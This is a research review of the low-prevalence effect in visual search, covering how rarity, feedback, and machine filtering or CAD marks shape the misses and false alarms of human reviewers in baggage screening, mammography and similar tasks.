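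Some of the extra misses are the price of avoiding false alarms. The best criterion follows from the two bell curves. With the midpoint between the peaks at zero, an amount of evidence x is e^(d'x) times as likely to come from an image with a target as from one without. Let p be the prevalence and let C be the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. Saying yes is worthwhile when C × p × e^(d'x) is greater than 1 − p. Solving for x gives the best cut-off:

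c = (ln[(1 − p)/p] − ln C) / d'

If both errors are equally serious, C is 1, so ln C is zero and the formula becomes c = ln[(1 − p)/p]/d'. The table uses a prevalence of 1% and a d' of 2.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best criterion | Misses | False alarms per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 90% | fewer than 1 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 56% | about 16 |
| 99 | 0 | 16% | about 160 |
| 1,000 | −1.2 | 2% | about 560 |

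A searcher who only wants to be right as often as possible should miss nine rare targets in ten. Real searchers miss fewer. If the volunteers in the 2005 tool experiment had no bias towards answering "present" or "absent" at 50% prevalence, their miss rate there implies a d' of about 3. A searcher with the same ability who maximised accuracy would have missed 23% of tools at 10% prevalence and 53% at 1%, whereas the volunteers missed 16% and 30%. Ishibashi and colleagues' volunteers had a criterion of 0.6 at 6% prevalence, below the value of about 0.76 that would have maximised accuracy. By this standard, people are too willing to report a target when targets are rare.

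The calculation treats each image as a single judgement, so it ignores the time spent searching. But a similar argument applies to quitting early. If another ten seconds of searching would reveal a target one time in five when one is present, that extra time would reveal a target in 10% of images at 50% prevalence, but in only 0.2% at 1% prevalence.

Telling screeners that missing a bomb is far worse than searching 99 bags needlessly may not be enough to prevent misses. Fleck and Mitroff gave people similar instructions, asking them to treat the tools like dangerous items in an airport, telling them it was imperative to miss none, and warning them against answering "no" automatically. People without the correction key still missed 31% of the rarest tools.

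One reason is that the criterion depends more on experience than on what people know. Ishibashi and colleagues showed searchers a symbol before each bag that signalled either a 50% or a 6% chance of a weapon. The searchers learned the symbols, estimating the chances at 46% and 13%, and searched somewhat longer after the 50% symbol, but their miss rate did not reliably change. Lau and Huang found in 2010 that misses followed the actual run of targets rather than the announced odds. If knowing the probability of a target doesn't change how often people miss it, a general warning about costs is unlikely to do better.

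A warning also doesn't change the everyday consequences of false alarms and misses. Moving from the top row of the table to the third means accepting about 160 false alarms to find seven more targets. The searcher has to deal with each false alarm, while a miss usually goes unnoticed. Telling searchers "Don't miss anything" also doesn't specify how many false alarms are acceptable. Actual incentives seem to have more effect. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that reward diminishes the low-prevalence effect, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports the same for people's own motivation. A job organised around the consequences of a miss may also keep the criterion close to neutral, as it apparently does for the BCSC radiologists. However, a lenient criterion helps only with items that the searcher looks at.

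### Remedies that failed

People answer too quickly when targets are rare, so one of the seven remedies Wolfe and colleagues tried in 2007 was to slow them down with "speeding tickets" for fast answers. Peltier and Becker (2017) recount in *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* that people took longer but missed just as many targets. They suggest that people decided at the usual time and then waited. Fleck and Mitroff objected that watching the clock may have been a distracting second task. Either way, the result counts against treating speed as the cause. Short search times indicate that people have inspected fewer items, but extra time does not by itself lead them to inspect more.

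Researchers have also made each search smaller by splitting the display in two and showing one half before the other, but this did not reduce misses of rare targets either. People apparently lower their effort in proportion to the size of the display. If they quit because a large display was too much work, smaller portions should have helped.

Peltier and Becker tried showing people which parts of a picture they had not yet searched. They tracked people's eyes as they searched *Where's Waldo?* pictures, 10% of which contained Waldo. In the first version, a grey film covered the picture and lifted wherever the person looked. The hit rate rose from 65% to 76%, and people searched for longer before saying Waldo was absent. The second version greyed out areas that people had already viewed. The hit rate fell from 66% to 53%, and people gave up ten seconds sooner. In the third version, the film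 lifted by itself, section by section, and the hit rate fell from 71% to 59%.

With the second version, people returned to 13% of areas, compared with 30% without the shading. In a picture that crowded, people can look at an area once and still miss Waldo, so Peltier and Becker switched to Ts and Ls, with one item in each area. Neither kind of shading helped. When the film lifted wherever people looked, they searched for 1.4 seconds longer before correctly answering "no", and their accuracy did not improve. Evidently, losing track of where they have looked is not the main reason people miss targets.

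*Errors in visual search* offers a reason for such failures. Misses of clearly visible targets appear to be almost entirely random, so there may be no particular kind of target or part of the image that a prompt could usefully highlight.

Changing the question worked better than any of these. In *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy*, people had to pick the item most similar to the target in every display, even when no target was there. The low-prevalence effect shrank dramatically in three experiments with about 40 adults each. People could no longer answer "no" by default or use that answer to end a search early, which fits the two-threshold account well. At a checkpoint, though, someone would still have to decide whether the most gun-like object in each bag was a gun, and rarity could affect that decision too.

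### Which explanations compete

Most of these explanations are compatible, because a search has several stages and rarity can cause errors at each. The searcher has to look at the target, recognise it before giving up, and press the right key. The serious conflicts arise when someone claims that one stage explains nearly all the misses. Fleck and Mitroff's original claim was one example, and the harder searches refuted it. Dewis and colleagues make another such claim in their paper's title, but their own data do not support it.

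The activation threshold and the quitting threshold are only partly competing explanations, because in a still image a higher activation threshold would explain why people quit early. In a moving display, the main alternative to a higher activation threshold is a stricter decision about each item. Eye tracking could help separate these two. If viewers never looked at the targets they missed, that would suggest a higher activation threshold, whereas looking at them without responding would suggest a stricter decision.

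The ideal-observer calculation is compatible with all of these explanations. It gives the best criterion for a given prevalence and set of costs, but doesn't explain how people arrive at theirs. It does show that not every extra miss is a lapse, since a perfectly attentive person who weighed misses and false alarms equally would miss even more targets.

The mix of causes probably varies with the task. An undo key should help someone who sorts a simple picture every second or two, but it will do little for a screener who never looked at the corner of the bag that held the gun.

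## Does feedback reduce the misses or increase them?

When targets are rare, telling people after every image whether they were right usually makes them miss more targets. The newly trained airport officers did better after a set of bags with feedback, but half the bags in that set held a threat. People learn from feedback both what targets look like and how common they are. When targets are rare, learning how rare they are can increase misses more than learning what they look like reduces them.

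### The pooled evidence

Caruso and colleagues compared people's performance at low prevalence (1% to 30%) and medium prevalence (40% to 60%). To combine studies with different tasks, they converted each difference to Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores. They subtracted the low-prevalence value from the medium-prevalence one, so a negative g for the criterion means people were stricter when targets were rare.

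Across 62 comparisons from 29 publications, the average g for the criterion was −1.80, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.14 to −1.46. Psychologists usually call 0.8 a large effect. For sensitivity, g was 0.13, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.37, so there was no reliable change. The criterion shift varied a lot between studies. Caruso and colleagues expect a new study to find a g between −3.50 and −0.10, a shift in the same direction but possibly a tiny one.

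The criterion shifted by 0.97 more in studies that gave feedback after every trial than in studies that gave none. The interval runs from 0.08 to 1.86, so the true difference could be trivial or as large as the average effect. This was one of two significant results among the 24 tests of this kind that Caruso and colleagues ran, and chance alone would produce about one. The feedback result deserves more trust than that suggests, because feedback was their main hypothesis. The other significant result was that the criterion shifted more when the gap in prevalence was wider. Expertise, type of image and time limits made no reliable difference. Neither did performance summaries at the end of a block of trials, but all six estimates for those came from one publication.

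Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when striking results are more likely to be published. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between tasks are the more likely cause. Part of the pattern may also be arithmetic, since the standard error of g grows with the size of g. About 140 comparisons qualified for the analysis, but more than half lacked the necessary data. If researchers are more likely to report the criterion when it has moved, the average of −1.80 overstates the shift. It would take a great deal of missing evidence to bring the average to zero, but much less to erase the difference between studies with and without feedback. Those studies also differed in other ways, so experiments that vary only the feedback are better evidence of its effect.

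### How accurate feedback makes people stricter

The searcher in the earlier example had a neutral criterion and searched 1,000 images, 10 of which contained targets. Accurate feedback after every image would confirm 832 "no" answers and eight "yes" answers, and report 158 false alarms and two misses. Nearly all of this feedback would encourage the searcher to answer "no" more often.

Schwark, Sandry and colleagues (2012), in *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search*, suggest that people try to keep their misses and false alarms equal in number. At 50% prevalence, this produces a neutral criterion. When targets are rare, there are many more chances for a false alarm than for a miss, so searchers must be very strict about reporting a target to keep the two numbers equal.

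The idea fits the 2005 tool experiment fairly well. The volunteers' results imply a d' of about 3. At that sensitivity, people who made as many misses as false alarms would miss about 18% of tools at 10% prevalence and 39% at 1%. The volunteers missed 16% and 30%, which is closer to those rates than to the ones that would have maximised accuracy.

### When a rare category expands

Without feedback, rarity can have the opposite effect. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue. They asked whether each dot was blue and did not tell people whether they were right. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for one group. That group began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, while a group with a constant share of blue dots did not change.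 Levari and colleagues used the term prevalence-induced concept change for this tendency to widen a category as its members become rare.

The change was hard to prevent. It still occurred when the researchers told people that blue dots would definitely become rarer, and when they instructed and paid people to be consistent. It also occurred with more complex judgements. When threatening faces became rare, people judged more of the neutral faces to be threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

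A searcher who behaved this way would miss fewer rare targets and raise more false alarms. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, tested whether feedback explains why searchers usually do the reverse. They had people judge 600 dots with feedback and 600 without, and each time cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10% after the first 200. Among the 51 people analysed, this cut led them to call fewer dots blue with feedback and more without it. Sensitivity barely changed. A second experiment, with shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, gave similar results, except that people who had the feedback half first did not widen the category in the half without feedback.

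Lyu and colleagues explain the reversal by what people can keep track of. With feedback, they can count their errors, and most of those are false alarms. Without it, they can only notice how often they say yes. If they start saying yes less often and don't realise that targets have become rarer, they may conclude that they have become too strict and start saying yes more readily.

This explanation implies that people who know targets are rare should miss more of them even without feedback. Lyu and colleagues' blast-cell paper uses this to explain why cytologists and radiologists missed more abnormalities when these were rare, although no one corrected their answers. It also cites an experiment in which announcing the prevalence before each block was enough to produce the effect. In Ishibashi and colleagues' experiment, however, a symbol before each bag showed the odds of a weapon, and searchers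 missed about as many weapons whatever odds it showed. An expectation that lasts for a whole block, or for years at work, may affect people more than one that changes with every image.

Concept change also seems to need a category with vague boundaries, since people can stretch "blue" or "unethical" more easily than "gun". Lyu and colleagues note that the low-prevalence effect appears with both clear and vague categories, whereas concept change is weaker and less consistent when there is a fairly clear standard for what counts as a target.

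### Road hazards with and without feedback

*Taking prevalence effects on the road* (Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe, 2022) ran the same test on a task closer to real surveillance of a moving scene. Drivers watched dashboard-camera clips lasting a third of a second and reported whether each contained a hazard, such as a pedestrian, an animal or a car braking suddenly. Hazards appeared in 50% of clips in one session and 4% (20 of 500) in another. Three groups of 16 drivers received different feedback.

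| Feedback after each clip | Misses at 50% | Misses at 4% | Criterion at 50% | Criterion at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On every answer | 18.2% | 39.7% | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| On misses only | 16.1% | 25.6% | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| None | 23.6% | 26.6% | 0.33 | 0.46 |

The small rise in misses without feedback was not statistically significant. All the drivers, including the group without feedback, saw their overall accuracy every 60 clips, but these summaries evidently did not have the effect of feedback after every clip.

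With full feedback, the average driver in the rare-hazard session missed about eight hazards and raised about seven false alarms, close to the equal numbers Schwark and colleagues predicted. (At 50% prevalence the prediction fails, with about 40 misses and 19 false alarms.) Without feedback, the average driver missed about five rare hazards and, judging by the group's average d' and criterion, raised nearly 30 false alarms. Full feedback therefore roughly halved total errors but increased misses. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm.

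Telling drivers only about their misses did not reduce misses of rare hazards much compared with no feedback. With 20 hazards and a miss rate of about a quarter, the average driver received only about five such messages in 500 clips. In a further experiment with hazards in 10% or 1% of clips, Kosovicheva and colleagues told half the drivers about the low-prevalence effect and asked them to look out for rare hazards. The warning made no significant difference, and across both groups, misses rose from 37% at 10% prevalence to 57% at 1%.

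Without feedback, the low-prevalence effect was probably small rather than absent. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalysed the data using 0-to-1 danger ratings of each clip from 48 other drivers. They estimated the danger rating at which drivers reported a hazard half the time. When hazards were rare, this threshold rose by 0.30 with full feedback, 0.23 with feedback on misses only and 0.13 with none, and all three rises were significant. With full feedback, drivers missed even the most dangerous quarter of hazards at least twice as often when hazards were rare.

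Song and Wolfe found no concept change without feedback. They suspect that road scenes vary too much for the concept to change, whereas the dots differed only in colour. The drivers also knew before the rare-hazard session that hazards would be relatively rare, so they had less reason to think they had become too strict.

Results from other tasks fall between those for the dots and the road. *How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) reports an online study of skin lesions that found the usual low-prevalence effect with feedback and a weak, statistically unreliable reversal without it. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), people searched for a T among Ls at 80% and 20% prevalence. The 106 people with feedback missed more targets at 20% and gave up sooner on displays without a target. The 98 people without feedback missed about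 as many at both levels but raised more false alarms at 20%. Cox's result suggests that doubt about one's own performance can loosen the criterion even when the target, like a T, is clearly defined. Across the experiments, the direction in which feedback moves the criterion is more consistent than where the criterion ends up without feedback.

### Exaggerating the misses

If true feedback draws attention to false alarms, false reports of missed targets could draw it to misses. Schwark and colleagues told people searching for letters that they had missed a target on 20% of the displays that had none. In a set of 1,000 displays with 10 targets, that would make targets seem present in about 21% of displays instead of 1%. People found more of the real targets and also raised more false alarms. They gained and lost points for their answers, which may have contributed.

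Melina Kunar and colleagues removed the points in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Sixty people without medical training searched 500 mammograms, 20 of which had a cancerous mass added. After each block, one group read that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they were missing about 40%. A second group read that they were missing about 16.5%, and a third received no feedback. The figures were not based on people's actual performance.

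The group that received the bad news missed fewer cancers than the group without feedback, by 1.6 standard deviations, but their false alarms rose by 1.3 standard deviations. They also took longer to declare a mammogram clear. Their d' did not change reliably, so they had become more willing to say yes, not better at recognising cancer. Good news affected neither kind of error. An alarming message can therefore move the criterion a long way even when it comes only at the end of a block, as these did, so the lack of a block-feedback effect in the meta-analysis does not mean that such summaries are harmless or useless.

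Kunar and colleagues then tried to prevent the extra false alarms by telling people that they were making too many misses and too many false alarms. False alarms were still higher than without feedback, and most of the drop in misses disappeared. The remaining drop was no longer reliable, although a moderate one could have gone undetected with 20 people per group. In a clinic, extra false alarms would mean calling more healthy women back for tests. Kunar and colleagues cite evidence that the resulting anxiety can last for up to a year and that some of these women later delay or decline screening.

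Lying to staff about their work is also an ethical problem, as Schwark and colleagues acknowledged, and it may not work for long. Lyu and colleagues argued in 2021 that people are unlikely to keep responding to information they know is unreliable. Kunar and colleagues chose plausible error rates but did not check whether participants believed them. Everyone in the bad-news group received the same four percentages, which staff who compared notes would soon discover. They might then distrust true feedback as well. False criticism may also hurt morale. People who received it rated their motivation at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 4.8 among those who received false praise.

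### When searchers seldom learn the truth

Researchers can give feedback after every image in a laboratory because they know the answers. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals checking identity documents, points out that a screener would be unnecessary if someone already knew the truth about each case. An employer can give immediate feedback on test images or inserted targets, but not on most real images.

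Caruso and colleagues conclude that laboratory studies with constant feedback may overestimate the low-prevalence effect in such jobs. That is plausible, but the effect can still occur there. Security officers and radiologists know from experience that targets are rare, and in tests without feedback, both groups missed a larger share of targets at low prevalence.

Feedback can also keep affecting people after it stops. In the blast-cell experiment, 12 novices did the half with feedback first. When the feedback stopped and blasts became common again, their average criterion was still 0.89, and they did not become less strict over the next 120 cells. Wolfe found a similar carry-over with skin lesions. A training course that showed targets as rarely as they occur in practice and gave feedback after every image could therefore leave trainees stricter than before.

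Real searchers often get lopsided feedback, because false alarms are discovered more easily than misses. Kosovicheva and colleagues describe the same imbalance in driving, where people often notice that they did not need to brake, and suggest that this may make them less likely to respond to real hazards. None of these experiments gave people feedback on their false alarms alone, which may be the closest match to a checkpoint, where screeners discover a false alarm within minutes by opening the bag but don't find out about a knife they missed.

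## How does machine filtering change the prevalence a reviewer sees?

A machine that sorts images before a person looks at them can raise, lower or not affect the prevalence of targets that person sees, depending on which images it passes on. A filter that passes on only the images it flags as suspicious raises prevalence. A system that acts on its confident detections and sends a person the rest lowers it. Software that marks suspicious images but still shows the person every image doesn't change it.

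All three arrangements exist. In a&s Adria's *Inside the Transformation of Airport X-Ray Screening*, a vendor describes checkpoints where operators see only the flagged bags. In 2022, *News & Newsletter* from CASRA, an aviation security research centre, still described this as a future possibility for a share of cabin bags. An email filter does the opposite when it quarantines obvious attacks and delivers the rest. In mammography, computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious areas, and the radiologist still reads every image.

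### The arithmetic

Let p be the prevalence before sorting, s₁ the share of targets that reach the person, and s₀ the share of other images that do. Of all the images, p × s₁ are targets that reach the person and (1 − p) × s₀ are non-targets that do. Therefore:

prevalence for the reviewer = p × s₁ / [p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀]

It is easier to see what this does in terms of odds, the number of targets for each non-target:

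odds for the reviewer = original odds × s₁/s₀

Suppose a million images contain 1,000 targets. A machine with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate would flag 950 targets and 49,950 other images.

If the reviewer sees only the flagged images, s₁/s₀ is 0.95/0.05, so the odds that an image contains a target rise 19-fold. The reviewer sees 50,900 images, of which 1.9% contain targets. The 949,100 discarded images include 50 targets, about one in 19,000.

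If the machine acts on the flagged images itself, the reviewer gets the same 949,100 images, and the odds that an image contains a target fall 19-fold, while the workload shrinks by only 5%. If the machine only marks images, the reviewer still sees all of them, so s₁ and s₀ are both 1 and the prevalence doesn't change.

| What the person sees | Images | Targets | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, with or without marks | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
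| Flagged images only | 50,900 | 950 | 1.9% |
| Flagged images only, with a false alarm rate of 0.1% | 1,949 | 950 | 49% |
| Everything except the flagged images | 949,100 | 50 | 0.005% |

Prevalence among the items the filter passes depends mostly on the filter's false alarm rate. Cutting that rate from 5% to 0.1% raises prevalence from 1.9% to 49%. Raising the hit rate from 95% to 100% would increase prevalence only from 1.9% to 2.0%, although it would save the 50 targets the filter would otherwise discard.

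Starting prevalence matters just as much, because even a very good filter can leave its reviewer with a low-prevalence task if targets are rare enough to begin with. TSA officers found a gun in about one of every 314,000 carry-on bags in 2024. With the filter that has 5% false alarms, about one in 16,500 flagged bags would contain a gun. Even with 0.1% false alarms, the rate would be about one in 330, which is close to the rate of cancer in North American breast screening.

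Real filters in breast screening would change prevalence much less than the worked case, partly because a cut-off that removes few cancers also passes many healthy exams. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* describes two cut-offs. One removed 17% of all exams and 1% of exams with cancer, and the other removed 47% and 7%. If there were six cancers per 1,000 exams before filtering, the radiologist would see about seven per 1,000 with the first cut-off and between ten and eleven with the second.

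*AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* applied a hypothetical filter to 99,489 exams from Norway. The filter would have withheld 55,150 exams from radiologists, including 15 of the 688 cancers. Prevalence in the exams they read would have roughly doubled, from 0.7% to 1.5%, while the withheld exams would have contained about one cancer per 3,700. The 688 include only cancers found by screening, so these figures don't show how the filter would have sorted the cancers that radiologists missed.

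### A worse reviewer in a better system

When a person sees only the images a filter flags, the share of all targets found is the filter's hit rate multiplied by the person's hit rate on the flagged images. Filtering increases that share only if the person's hit rate rises enough to make up for the targets the filter misses.

The rough rule from the 2005 tool experiment, extrapolated well beyond its data, gives miss rates of 44% at a prevalence of 0.1%, 26% at 1.9% and 62% at one in 19,000. At these rates, a reviewer who searched all million images alone would find about 560 of the 1,000 targets, while a reviewer who searched only the images the machine flagged would find about 700. If the machine acted on its own detections and the reviewer searched the remaining images, the machine would catch 950 targets and the reviewer would find 19 of the other 50, for a total of 969.

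These totals are only illustrations, since they assume that flagged images are no harder than average. Flagged images are probably harder, because a filter's false alarms tend to look like targets. Letting the machine act alone also means acting on 49,950 false alarms. But the example shows that a person's miss rate can rise sharply while the number of missed targets falls.

That distinction matters for what Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, call the prevalence paradox: as automation removes attacks, people become more likely to fail on the ones that remain. Their volunteers did simulated clerical work with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were cyberattacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate, and accuracy fell with the logarithm of the attack rate, as Mitroff and Biggs also found in the phone game.

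Sawyer and Hancock's experiment is good evidence that rarity affects people outside baggage screening and mammography. It is weaker evidence of the size of the effect, since each person in the 1% condition met only three attacks. It also doesn't show that filtering lets more attacks through. Going from 20% to 1% cuts the number of attacks in 300 emails from 60 to three, so the total number of successful attacks could rise only if fewer than three of the original 60 had succeeded. Sawyer and Hancock also consider someone deliberately keeping attacks rare so that the human operator fails.

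*Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*, a 2025 X-ray study, compared real inspectors' decisions with those of a contraband-detection model on 33,819 images, and an expert then judged both. Contraband was common, appearing in 26% of images. The model flagged 13,240 images, of which 63% contained contraband. Of the 20,579 it cleared, 339 did, or one in 61.

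The inspectors had missed 840 images with contraband, while the model missed 339, all of which the inspectors had caught. If the inspectors had seen only the flagged images, they would have needed to raise their hit rate on those from 90% to 94% to find as many as before. It's unclear from the counts whether the higher prevalence would have raised it that much. The counts also include no image that both the inspectors and the model wrongly cleared, which suggests that the expert's review may also have missed some contraband.

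### Radiologists with a list that is half cancers

Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, come closer to showing what enrichment does to professionals. They took old screening mammograms from 379 women who had a cancer diagnosis within two years and 379 who did not. Three breast radiologists read the exams without knowing that half the women had cancer. As in ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read each exam, and two discussed any exam that either reader had flagged. Six weeks later, the radiologists read the exams again with marks and scores from a commercial AI system.

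The table compares their decisions with those of the original screening radiologists. The d' and c values are calculated from the hit and false alarm rates.

| Reading | Hits | False alarms | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 2% | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Half cancers, no AI | 81% | 33% | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Half cancers, with AI | 75% | 14% | 1.8 | 0.2 |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually realised that cancer was common and became readier to report it. The criterion did move in that direction, but this can't fully explain the results, because d' also fell by almost half. If only the criterion had moved, an 81% hit rate would have come with a false-alarm rate of about 6%, not 33%. The study radiologists were different people from the original ones, they had no access to biopsy history or reported symptoms, and their false alarms would not send anyone for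 a biopsy. All of these differences could have contributed, so the study supports the direction of the shift but is weak evidence of its size behind a real filter, where prevalence might be 1% or 2%.

The AI's marks partly reversed the shift. Researchers had set its cut-off in an earlier study to match the average radiologist's false alarm rate in ordinary screening, so it flagged fewer exams than the radiologists did. When the radiologists read with the AI, they found 16 cancers they had missed without it but missed 39 they had found without it, and false alarms fell from 124 to 53. They always read the exams without AI first, so some of the change may have come from seeing them a second time.

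Some proposed systems would sort exams by risk and still have people read all of them. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect radiologists to become stricter on a low-risk list, just as the radiologists in their study became more lenient on a list with many cancers. Radiologists would then apply their strictest criteria to the few cancers that the software had ranked low.

### When the filter is weak on one type of target

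An overall hit rate can hide large differences between types of target. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 targets are guns and 100 are bombs, and that the filter catches 99% of the guns and 59% of the bombs. Its overall hit rate is still 95%, but the passed stream contains 891 guns and 59 bombs. The filter has raised the number of guns per bomb from nine to about 15. In general, filtering multiplies the ratio of two types by the ratio of their hit rates.

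The reviewer still sees bombs more often than before, in about one in 860 images instead of one in 10,000. But the prevalence of guns has risen more, so the relative prevalence of bombs has dropped. The first change should reduce the share of bombs missed, while the second should increase it. Becker and colleagues' two-letter experiment and the phone game both suggest that low relative prevalence adds misses, but neither involved a filter, so they don't show whether this reviewer would find a larger or smaller share of the bombs than before. Either way, the reviewer never sees the 41 bombs in the discarded stream.

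Reviewers could be more likely to miss a new kind of weapon. If the filter flags it no more often than it flags harmless bags, the weapon is as rare among the bags passed to the reviewer as it was originally, while familiar targets are many times more common. The reviewer would then get regular practice at finding familiar targets but little at finding the new weapon.

If the machine acts on its own detections instead, the reviewer is left with nine guns and 41 bombs. This division of labour seems sensible because the machine handles bombs badly, but the reviewer now has to find 50 targets in nearly a million images.

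### Deferring the difficult cases

Another approach lets the machine decide whenever it is confident, whether the answer is yes or no, and gives a person the uncertain cases. Computer scientists call training such systems "learning to defer." The effect on prevalence isn't obvious in advance, because the machine removes both easy targets and easy non-targets from what the reviewer sees.

*Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral algorithms. Selective Prediction defers a case when the classifier has low confidence in its best answer. Compare Confidence also trains a model to predict human error and compares its estimate with the classifier's confidence. Realizable Surrogate trains the classifier and the deferral score together.

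The first experiment used chest X-rays, where the task was to identify a collapsed lung and the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training images. When the algorithms had to defer about 10% of all cases to a person, they deferred between 38% and 48% of the rarer class. If the test images had the same mix as the training images, the rarer class would have made up about 12% to 16% of the cases the person saw, four or five times its original share.

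They then made one class rarer in the training data of three other collections and retrained the systems. The table shows that class's share of the deferred cases before and after the change.

| Collection | Realizable Surrogate | Selective Prediction | Compare Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy images | 51% to 90% | 53% to 91% | 46% to 67% |
| Tweets, sorted by offensiveness | 47% to 93% | 47% to 92% | 50% to 90% |
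| Photographs in ten categories | 6% to 30% | 7% to 27% | 7% to 33% |

This is probably because a classifier with few examples of a class is less confident about it. The opposite happened to the bombs, because a simple filter withholds the targets it fails to recognise. A deferring system sends such targets to a person unless the classifier is confidently wrong about them.

Pesenti and colleagues next tested how a lopsided set of cases affects people. They recruited 300 people online and kept 226, after excluding those who had repeatedly left the browser tab. Each person classified 150 galaxy images as "smooth" or "non-smooth". Realizable Surrogate had deferred all the images. The galaxies were 90% smooth for 72 people, 10% smooth for 81, and evenly split for 73. Everyone received the same instructions, saw six examples of each type beforehand, and got no feedback during the task.

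| Share of smooth galaxies | Accuracy on smooth | Accuracy on non-smooth |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 62% | 86% |
| 50% | 72% | about 78% |
| 10% | 79% | about 65% |

The two approximate figures follow from each group's overall accuracy. People did worse on whichever type was common. The low-prevalence effect would have made them worse on the rare type, so Pesenti and colleagues don't attribute the result to it. They tentatively favour the test-taker's effect, in which students who have ticked the same answer several times in a row doubt themselves and change a correct answer to fit the pattern they expect.

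The answers fit this kind of explanation. The accuracy figures imply that people called about 57% of the galaxies smooth when 90% were, and about 40% when 10% were. They seem to have kept their answers fairly close to an even split. Their ability to tell the types apart changed much less, with a d' of about 1.4, 1.4 and 1.2 in the three groups.

The more direct evidence for the test-taker's effect is less convincing. Pesenti and colleagues found that in the lopsided groups, but not the balanced one, a switch from one answer to the other was more likely to be wrong after a longer run of identical answers. But some of this would happen even if people paid no attention to runs. When most galaxies are smooth, long runs of answers are mostly runs of "smooth", so the switch that ends one is usually to "non-smooth", which is usually wrong. Given the accuracy rates in the 90% group, if each answer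 were independent of the one before, switches would be right 64% of the time after a single answer and 43% after five identical ones. The researchers' statistical model allowed for differences between images, which may have removed part of this pattern but probably not all of it.

The result also resembles prevalence-induced concept change, the widening of a rare category that Levari and colleagues found with coloured dots. Their participants also had no feedback, but the mix of dots changed partway through. The mix of galaxies was constant, and accuracy stayed about the same throughout the session.

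A checkpoint officer is unlikely to expect a threat in half of all bags, so this effect may be small there. It could matter more for someone who starts reviewing images from a new filter without knowing what mix to expect. If most of the flagged images contain real targets but the reviewer assumes that about half are false alarms, they may dismiss real ones. Pesenti and colleagues suggest warning people that deferred cases may be unevenly distributed, but they did not test whether the warning works.

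### Marks on images that people still see

Marks do not change overall prevalence, but they divide the images into two groups with very different prevalences. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017), in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, had 24 volunteers search 5,000 mammograms, 2% of which had a cancer added. A red box, as if from CAD software, appeared on 1,250 of the images. The box surrounded the cancer in 60 of these and was in the wrong place in another 20 that contained a cancer. The remaining 1,170 had no cancer. Another 20 images contained a cancer but had no box. Prevalence was therefore 6.4% among the marked images and 0.5% among the unmarked.

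| Mark on an image with cancer | Misses at 2% prevalence | Misses at 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Box around the cancer | 5.6% | 0.1% |
| Box in the wrong place | 14.8% | 2.5% |
| No box | 25.8% | 1.7% |

Averaged over all 100 cancers, people missed 11.5% at low prevalence. In an earlier experiment without boxes, a different group missed 10.2%. The groups searched different numbers of images, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the boxes helped overall. With the boxes, people missed fewer of the marked cancers but more of the unmarked ones.

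Kunar and colleagues attribute this to over-reliance, saying that people come to depend on the marks and search less carefully without them. Prevalence offers a related explanation, since an unmarked image was 12 times less likely to contain a cancer. It would also explain why people missed fewer cancers with a misplaced box than with none, because even a misplaced box meant that a cancer was more likely. But the pattern reversed when people looked for a variety of masses. They missed 24% of cancers with a misplaced box and 16% with no box, as if the box had drawn their attention away. In that experiment, there was no reliable low-prevalence effect when marks were used, but false alarms were very frequent, at 32% on unmarked images and 47% on marked ones.

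The timing of the marks affects people's errors. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), cancers appeared in 10% of images. When marks appeared with the image, people missed 26% of cancers and raised false alarms on 30% of the images without cancer. When people could ask for the marks after a first look, they did so only 34% of the time. They missed more cancers (32%) but raised fewer false alarms (17%). In a second experiment, people always saw the marks after searching the image themselves. They missed fewer cancers than when the marks appeared from the start, with no increase in false alarms.

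Replacing the box with a written message does not remove over-reliance. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested 152 people in four experiments. People missed more cancers when every image carried a verdict, including "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely", than when a message appeared only on suspicious images. They missed the fewest when the only message was "Cancer Present". At least for volunteers, marking an image as clear seems to be worse than showing no message on it.

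Professionals can also err by ignoring the machine. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 airport screeners in a simulated task with software that marked possible explosives. The researchers varied the share of alarms that were true, known as the positive predictive value, which is the prevalence among marked images. When it was 30% and the false alarm rate was 20%, screeners ignored about half of the true alarms on difficult targets, which the researchers call a strong cry-wolf effect. CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021) cites several other studies in which people followed alarms more often when more of them were true.

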